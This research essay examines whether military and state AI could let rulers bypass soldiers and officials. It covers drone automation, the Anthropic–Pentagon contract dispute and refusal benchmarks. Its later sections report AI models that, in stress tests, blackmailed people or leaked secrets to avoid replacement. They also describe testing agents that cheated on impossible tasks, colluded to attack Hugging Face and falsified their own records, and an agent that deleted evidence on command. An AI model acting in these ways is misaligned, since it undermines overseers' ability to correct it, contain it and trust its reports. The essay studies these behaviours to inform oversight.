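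Replacing individual soldiers has become much easier, however. CSIS found that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day, far less time than it took to learn to fly one by hand. An experienced pilot who refuses an order is hard to replace, but if others can learn the job within a day, her commander can give it to someone more obedient. An army might therefore keep as many people as before while each of them loses much of the power to refuse orders. Headcounts would not show this change, though it would suit a ruler nearly as well as a smaller army.

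### Why armies automate

Jamming explains much of the drone automation in Ukraine. A drone without a radio link has nothing to jam and doesn't give away its operator's position. If this is the main reason for automation, software should first take over in the final approach to the target, where the link is most likely to fail. Both sides did automate that stage first. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that many drones in this war now steer themselves over the last 500 metres.

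A shortage of people explains much of the rest of the automation. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials described removing their soldiers from direct combat as necessary for survival. American intelligence has too few analysts to look through all the satellite images available. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

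Rivalry speeds up automation because each army has to respond to the other's latest move. When Ukraine jammed Russia's drones, Russia switched to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine invested in AI. RUSI is more cautious than most about what AI adds to American targeting, but in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* it warns that armies may sacrifice human consideration for speed as these tools become routine.

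None of these explanations involves a ruler who wants to stop depending on his soldiers. Such a ruler would presumably start by automating the units that protect him from his own people, such as riot police and palace guards, whereas Ukraine started with supply runs and attacks on Russian vehicles. The origins of military automation therefore fit the ordinary-politics reading best.

They do not rule out the other two. Forethought's robot-army scenario also begins with hurried purchases under threat from a rival, like those Ukraine and Russia are making. The factories, training data and software will outlast the war, and a future government could use them for purposes nobody intended in 2026.

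Rivalry also drives gradual disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Ukraine could hardly give up AI guidance now, because if its hit rates fell back to 10–20%, it would need several times as many drones and crews to do the same damage. But people still choose its war aims, and its commanders decide where to fight and what kinds of target to attack. The November treaty talks ended without binding rules, and KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), a report on the talks, describes humans as still "very remotely" in control for now.

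### Use against a state's own population

None of these accounts documents a state using an armed autonomous weapon on its own population. Human Rights Watch reports that governments at a United Nations meeting in 2025 discussed, as a future concern, machines taking lives in policing as well as on the battlefield. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, since accounts of wars seldom cover domestic policing and a government would have strong reasons to hide such an attack.

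Sudan's civil war comes closest. According to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, drones, some of them semi-autonomous, caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026. The total does not separate casualties by which side launched the drones or by whether the drones steered themselves. It does show that drones can cause large numbers of civilian casualties in a civil war.

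Israel's Lavender system reportedly scored nearly everyone in Gaza. The people there are not Israeli citizens, but a government could do the same with records on its own citizens. It would still need people to make the arrests or carry out the killings, as Iran's government did in January 2026 despite its surveillance cameras.

Autonomous drones could make a dictator less dependent on his army even if they never become able to make arrests. A few hundred loyal drone operators might be enough to scatter the kind of crowd that, in Svolik's account, a dictator needs his army to suppress. The ruler would have to be willing to kill at random, but the operators could work from a place where they would never see the people their drones hit. The rest of the army would then have less bargaining power.

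However, those soldiers would probably have drones too, and so might the crowd. The computer in the Russian drones sells for as little as $249. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build autonomous weapons, as Mother Jones reports. This is frightening, but it also makes it harder for a ruler to monopolize these weapons.

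## Contracts, court rulings and treaty talks

Laws, contracts and treaties could also limit what governments do with autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. The most detailed record of an attempt to set such limits comes from the United States. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of Claude, and the government tried to bar the company from government business.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

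On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He gave the order in a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. The clause would let the military use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's own rules prohibited.

The memo also made it harder for people inside the department to refuse. Anyone who turns down a data request from the department's central AI office has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. Officials therefore can't assume that the department's own safety rules will stay in force.

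Hegseth wrote in his memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't reliably do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry to push states into this kind of reasoning, so the memo gives some support to the view that these trends point to AI-driven control. But armies rushed out unreliable weapons in arms races long before AI. Hegseth also told managers to buy modular systems whose parts the military can replace quickly, which should help people stay in control.

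### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic already let military customers do more than ordinary ones, including offensive cyber operations, and it had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon-wide platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

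Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and surveillance for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model might remove. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem that would get worse as models improve.

Suppose an agency legally buys the location records of a million phones from a data broker. If an analyst needed ten minutes to work out where each owner sleeps, worships and protests, the job would take 83 analysts a year, and probably nobody would order it. With a capable AI system, a few people might finish it in days. The shortage of analysts would then no longer protect the phones' owners, even though the law had not changed.

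Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its bans, because it could not see what the military asked Claude and could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered. The bans would have worked only as long as the military kept its word or someone inside it reported a breach. Amodei later told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike on the Iranian school, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

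### How the government responded

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a supplier that the military may exclude because its products could endanger sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since one implies that the company endangers national security and the other that it is essential to it.

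Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that needed time to replace it up to six months. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Both men made these announcements on social media. Within about a week the Treasury had removed Claude, and the departments of state, health and veterans affairs had cancelled or suspended its use.

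Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The government justified it solely with a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote three days after the announcements. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, though the government later conceded that the company had no such access. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here."

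### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled that most of them were illegal. But the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for the District of Columbia, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

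| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | The errors did harm | The errors were harmless |
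| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the measures | Exclusion stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The difference between the laws explains much of this. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals judges distinguished Lin's reasoning from their own case instead of rejecting it. But they and Lin also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling the company a risk, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The appeals judges had already attributed the designation to the company's refusal, in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The deadline also fell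 on the day after Amodei's statement, so the timing fits both explanations. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business is better evidence for Lin's explanation, because a department that merely distrusted Claude had no need to stop a caterer from using it.

One episode shows how far the two courts differed on what makes AI risky. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were malicious. The appeals majority counted them as evidence that Claude might fail soldiers in combat, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority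 required only that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat a limit that a company builds into its AI as a security risk, even when the company means no harm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that no company can promise to build AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

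On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence for a forecast unless we also know how many such rulings the court left in place.

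The ordinary-politics reading fits this part of the record well. A president overreached, Judge Lin stopped him within four weeks, and a higher court partly disagreed with her. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and still do business, but left the Pentagon free to pick another supplier. Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the rulings will give Americans no more legal protection from AI surveillance than they had in 2025.

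### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to letting a supplier decide. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supports the Pentagon on practical grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

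Michael told the courts that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. An officer under attack could hardly wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond the bans, and the company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Still, if the Pentagon has to request exceptions, the company must decide during a war whether to grant them.

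Some critics of the AI companies share the worry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to private corporations deciding questions of warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. The power to withhold AI from an army could also serve worse purposes than Anthropic's. A company's owner might use it to stop a massacre, or to make an elected government drop an investigation of his company. Forethought's hidden-loyalty scenario also begins with the head of an AI company, so a strong company veto is not a safe way to prevent rule through AI.

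However, leaving the limits to the law protects people only where the law covers the use. Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because American law permits some domestic surveillance, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Michael answered that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harm. The Pentagon's denial of any such plans also gives little protection, because it doesn't bind the next defence secretary. If Congress wrote the two bans into law, that would meet both the Pentagon's objection and Anthropic's, since elected officials would have set the limits.

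### What the other companies accepted

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the records and received more than 400 heavily redacted pages. (It is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", brief officials on where AI was heading, and forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in those forecasts. The Pentagon could share its plans and mission details with the companies.

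The companies' positions diverged when the Pentagon wanted to run their models on its classified networks. OpenAI reportedly finalised its deal on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement forbids using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound at least as strict as those Anthropic had asked for, but The Intercept reads the deal as allowing whatever the government considers legal. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't tell who would check compliance.

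The surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon originally protected only "private information", which left out location, browsing and financial data that the government buys from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon extended the clause to data bought commercially. The first version would have let the government buy a million phones' records, so a company can announce a ban on mass surveillance and still sign a contract that allows a good deal of it. Public attention seems to have helped bring about the change, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned that attention when he explained the revision.

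Less is known about Google and xAI because the government has not yet released their contracts for classified networks. In February a senior official told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their ordinary-user safeguards for Pentagon work. One of them had already accepted use for "all lawful purposes", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). The official was negotiating with Anthropic at the time and had a reason to make the company look isolated.

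### A request for AI that seldom refuses

One of the released documents describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this document was the signed contract, then told the reporters hours later to disregard his answer. OpenAI confirms that the Pentagon proposed the phrase but says it rejected the proposal. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract. Outsiders can't check whether the 27 February agreement includes it, because the government blacked out the matching section.

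A military is nearly as likely to request AI that seldom refuses under ordinary politics as under rule through AI. A would-be dictator would certainly want such a model, but so would an ordinary general, because an army at war ranks airstrike targets every day and the public version of ChatGPT declines to help with that. Whether the military's version still refuses a plainly illegal order, such as listing opposition politicians to arrest, would be more revealing. "Any lawful use" formally forbids such an order, but if the model has learned to comply with nearly everything, only the officials who decide what counts as lawful could stop it.

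Under its contract, OpenAI will send engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combat commands, which puts some new people in a position to object. The engineers may notice misuse that Anthropic could never have seen from outside, though secrecy rules would make it hard for them to tell anyone.

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced a supplier

Michael told reporters that by 10 September, a little over six months after Trump's order, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish within the month. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon a delay and some lawsuits, whereas the refusal of Tunisia's army chief helped end a presidency in days. This contrast is the strongest support in the record for the rule-through-AI reading, because it suggests that a government can overcome a supplier's moral objections much more easily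 than an army's.

Anthropic's refusal was weak mainly because it had competitors. If four companies each had a 50% chance of refusing a demand and decided independently, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. Even if each were 80% likely to refuse, the government would find a willing supplier more often than not. The decisions aren't independent, though, because punishing one company frightens the others. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Employees could make a supplier harder to replace by refusing at several companies at once. Staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers kept their contracts.

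The speed of the change also suggests that AI is not yet in control, since officials could remove an AI system from most of their classified work in half a year. But they gave the work to other AI systems rather than back to people, so the episode doesn't show whether the Pentagon could still manage without any AI.

### Military exceptions and the Geneva conference

The EU AI Act would not have settled the dispute, because it exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

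International rules are at an earlier stage. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted the conference to order negotiations on a legally binding text after more than ten years of discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped the treaty would be finished by the end of the year. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

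The conference did not agree to this. Instead, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and then recommend whether it should be binding, A News reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In the statements A News quotes, neither named the governments that had blocked agreement. In earlier rounds, Russia opposed a new treaty and the United States preferred a voluntary code of conduct.

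Members of the convention act by consensus, so one government can block a text that almost everyone else wants. Committees of the UN General Assembly need only a majority, and a month before the conference, 163 states in one of them backed a call for negotiations. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters aren't binding.

Even the Red Cross's proposal would miss some cases. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was probably aiming at propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered it, though a ban on unpredictable weapons might have. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender either, because an officer formally approved each name. Two years is also a long time in this field, given how quickly AI guidance has spread in Ukraine.

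Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Russia already uses autonomous weapons, so its neighbours would have the same reason to stay out of or leave a ban on them.

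## Experiments with AI models and the people who use them

Rules for military AI often require a person to approve each attack. This protects people only if the approver sometimes says no, so researchers have tested how readily people accept a machine's advice. They have also tested language models by asking them to act for leaders in an imaginary war or to help someone gain power.

### Whether people defer to machines

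*Automation bias* means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* means rejecting its advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Both can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence systems misidentified aircraft and three people died, partly because crews routinely left the systems on automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

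Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify planes, a task that junior soldiers do. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

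People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was wrong half the time, it would have contradicted about half of their first answers. They therefore probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them most often, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed the AI more often than the human.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that this group had a 25% chance of switching answers after AI advice, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most.

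These participants were members of the public answering a survey, and soldiers might behave differently. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, about 8% of cadets and 18% of civilians followed it, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, as a sensible user should.

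The cadets' training may explain their better judgement, but the study can't prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer was right, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

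### Why approval may not mean control

In the easier rounds, cadets could compare the plane with a guide and see that the advice was wrong. An officer who approves a name on a target list may see only the software's own summary. If so, even a well-trained officer has nothing to check it against. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

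Officers may also be following orders. If standing procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them. Kahn and colleagues similarly think that early reports of Lavender reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders accepted. If so, people still controlled the strikes, but commanders made the important decision before any officer saw a name.

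Better software could weaken an officer's control even as it reduces mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and officers approve 8% of the wrong ones, as the cadets did, so eight mistakes get through. A later version gets only ten targets wrong, but officers have come to trust it and approve five of those. The army has good reason to prefer the new system because fewer mistakes get through, although its officers now catch only 50% of the wrong targets instead of 92%. If someone later changed the software to target the wrong people, the officers would be less able to stop it.

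### Language models in simulated crises

Officers might also ask AI whether to fight at all. In an early test of this, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of a language model run eight invented countries, which could negotiate, arm themselves or attack (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). The five models they tried are now several generations old. All of them escalated at times, often unpredictably, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons.

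Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent.

Games like these may exaggerate the danger. A model that has learned from novels and war histories may treat a nuclear crisis as a story that needs a climax. A game with a winner makes concessions look like defeat, and nobody dies if the player makes a mistake. To find out whether models are more aggressive than people, researchers would need people to play the same game under the same rules.

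The results also depend on the instructions. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was cautious when play was open-ended but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier war game substantially reduced escalation, and concludes that calls to keep such models out of national security work are premature. This is reassuring, because whoever writes the instructions can make the models more careful. But a staff officer who adds "we need an answer by noon" might unknowingly change the advice a president receives.

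A model's tendency to use nuclear weapons matters only if leaders follow its advice or let it act alone, and they may have a reason to let it act alone. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system can be more credible because people have less control over it. A government could therefore deliberately give up its power to stop an attack in order to frighten an enemy. That incentive matters more for the AI-in-control reading than how often a model chose to escalate in a game.

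### Requests to help with a power grab

Human soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders. Few studies have tested whether AI would do the same when somebody tries to seize power, but researchers have tested narrower political tasks. For instance, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) found that most of the 17 models tested would at least sometimes help with authoritarian states' influence campaigns abroad.

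*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) addressed the question more directly. It gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on what authoritarian rulers have done, such as building a mass surveillance system or ending judges' independence under the guise of modernising the courts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

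The differences almost disappeared when Hall asked for routine changes to software that plainly served a repressive purpose. All five models complied with nearly all such requests. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for finding and disrupting dissidents. Much of the daily work of a repressive state probably consists of routine tasks like these, and a real ministry could easily describe its software more innocently than Hall did.

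AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings. He also notes that a test of public models can't show what an official or a company insider could do with special access. His newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic has since begun using the test to train its models as well as to evaluate them, and that Claude Opus 4.8 does better on it. This training could make the models more resistant in general, but could also teach them to recognise this kind of test.

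*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, on 576 requests involving power. The models refused 3% of requests in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, and 24% of those in which the user would take it from someone else. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 14% when the target was an individual to 41% when it was a whole society.

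The models therefore helped with most attempts to take power from a society, but the requests specified no harmful or illegal means, and taking power can be legitimate, as when an opposition party wins an election. *PowerBench* is better evidence of how models differ from each other than of whether they would help with a coup. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, and this variation matters because a would-be dictator needs only one capable model that will help.

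An agent that works for an organisation may be under more pressure to obey than a public chatbot. In an experiment described in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), the head of a company orders an AI agent to destroy messages that are evidence of fraud and violent crime. The agent obeyed in most runs. Amazon's Nova 2 and the Chinese model GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. The experiment involved a company rather than a state, but a loyal AI workforce like the one Forethought describes would also have to be willing to put a superior's orders above the law.

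### Refusals that protect the ruler

A model that often refuses requests may not protect against dictatorship, because it may refuse to help the ruler's opponents. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) find in *Blind Refusal* that models routinely decline to help people get around rules, even when the rules are unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same political requests but changed the country. Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to help organise a gathering than requests to express an opinion, even if the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that Chinese censorship also often tolerates complaints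 but suppresses attempts to organise. Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the models' pattern of refusals, since models from different countries also differ in their training data and design.

Models made elsewhere may have a similar weakness. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticising the authorities in repressive countries, compared with 14% of such requests about freer countries. Models could therefore give a dissident who wants a flyer less help than an official who wants a small repair to the system that tracks her.

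### Models that act against instructions

AI that seeks power would make people more likely to lose control, though the AI-in-control reading does not require it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises stress tests in which 16 models worked as agents in simulated companies. When a model faced replacement, or its goal conflicted with its operator's, it sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked company secrets. Every major model did at least some harm of this kind, and some ignored instructions that clearly forbade it.

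Resisting replacement matters because people keep control of an AI system partly by being able to replace it. But researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results can't show how common it would be in an ordinary office. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) notes a similar limit in the evidence on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Most of the laboratory evidence it cites comes from models that researchers had given such a goal, and the evidence from other models is preliminary. It also predicts that future models could recognise when someone is testing them, which would make a good result harder to trust.

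*PowerBench* found that models were more likely to refuse a request when the user claimed to be an AI agent, especially if the request involved power. This is a little reassuring, but an agent could get around it by pretending to be human, as Martorell and colleagues point out, and agents that share a task may cooperate anyway.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

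OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, intending each to work alone. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. At least one stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, according to the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

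The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them took over as coordinator from the agent that had started the message board, and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments whose results would help the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

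Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their counts are therefore approximate, but they had over a thousand complete transcripts, and there is little doubt about the main events.

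The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Nobody knows how many runs passed without incident, so the count can't give a failure rate. It does support the warning in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test.

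### Breaking a limit and keeping power

The agents broke their limits to finish a task and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, were trying to get a passing score. That is different from gaining lasting control over an institution. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, and neither company depended on those agents for its decisions. To control a ministry, AI systems would have to keep their influence from one task to the next, and officials would have to be unable to govern without them.

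Some of what the agents did would still be useful for holding on to power. The project continued when one agent took over from another, so stopping a single agent might not stop what it had begun. A ministry that checks its AI systems by reading their records couldn't rely on those records if the systems could alter them. It would be unusual for 700 human officials to join a burglary within a few days of meeting, though officials also hide mistakes and protect each other.

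A government could reduce these risks by giving agents less access, keeping records where the agents can't reach them and using fewer agents at once. These measures take time and money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rivalry will make governments unwilling to spend either, and no laboratory experiment tests that claim.

### From the laboratory to the state

Laboratories mostly test models that anyone can buy, but a state can ask for a version that refuses less, as the Pentagon did. The refusal tests therefore support one part of the rule-through-AI reading, that a ruler could find AI more obedient than many soldiers. They don't show that this AI could do the soldiers' work, because a model that can write a plan for a police state may not be able to carry it out.

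The experiments on deference and the incidents with agents are more relevant to AI-driven control than the political requests are. An official who can't verify a proposal will probably approve it, and an agent that falsifies its records makes verification harder. If both happened in the same office, the official could keep signing decisions she no longer controlled.

But each experiment lasted minutes or days, and the people in charge could end it without losing anything they needed. A finance ministry that had used AI to collect taxes for ten years could not switch it off so easily, even if the software had never disobeyed an instruction. The AI-in-control reading is mostly about that kind of dependence, which experiments have not yet reproduced.

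## Which observations would separate the three readings

Evidence of long-term dependence on AI has to come from governments themselves, and the conclusion someone should draw from it depends partly on their starting belief. Expert surveys are a weak source for that belief.

### Expert estimates as starting beliefs

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. Around 70% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), more than half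 were this concerned about authoritarian control. In a small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, most also saw the main dangers in how people use AI (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*).

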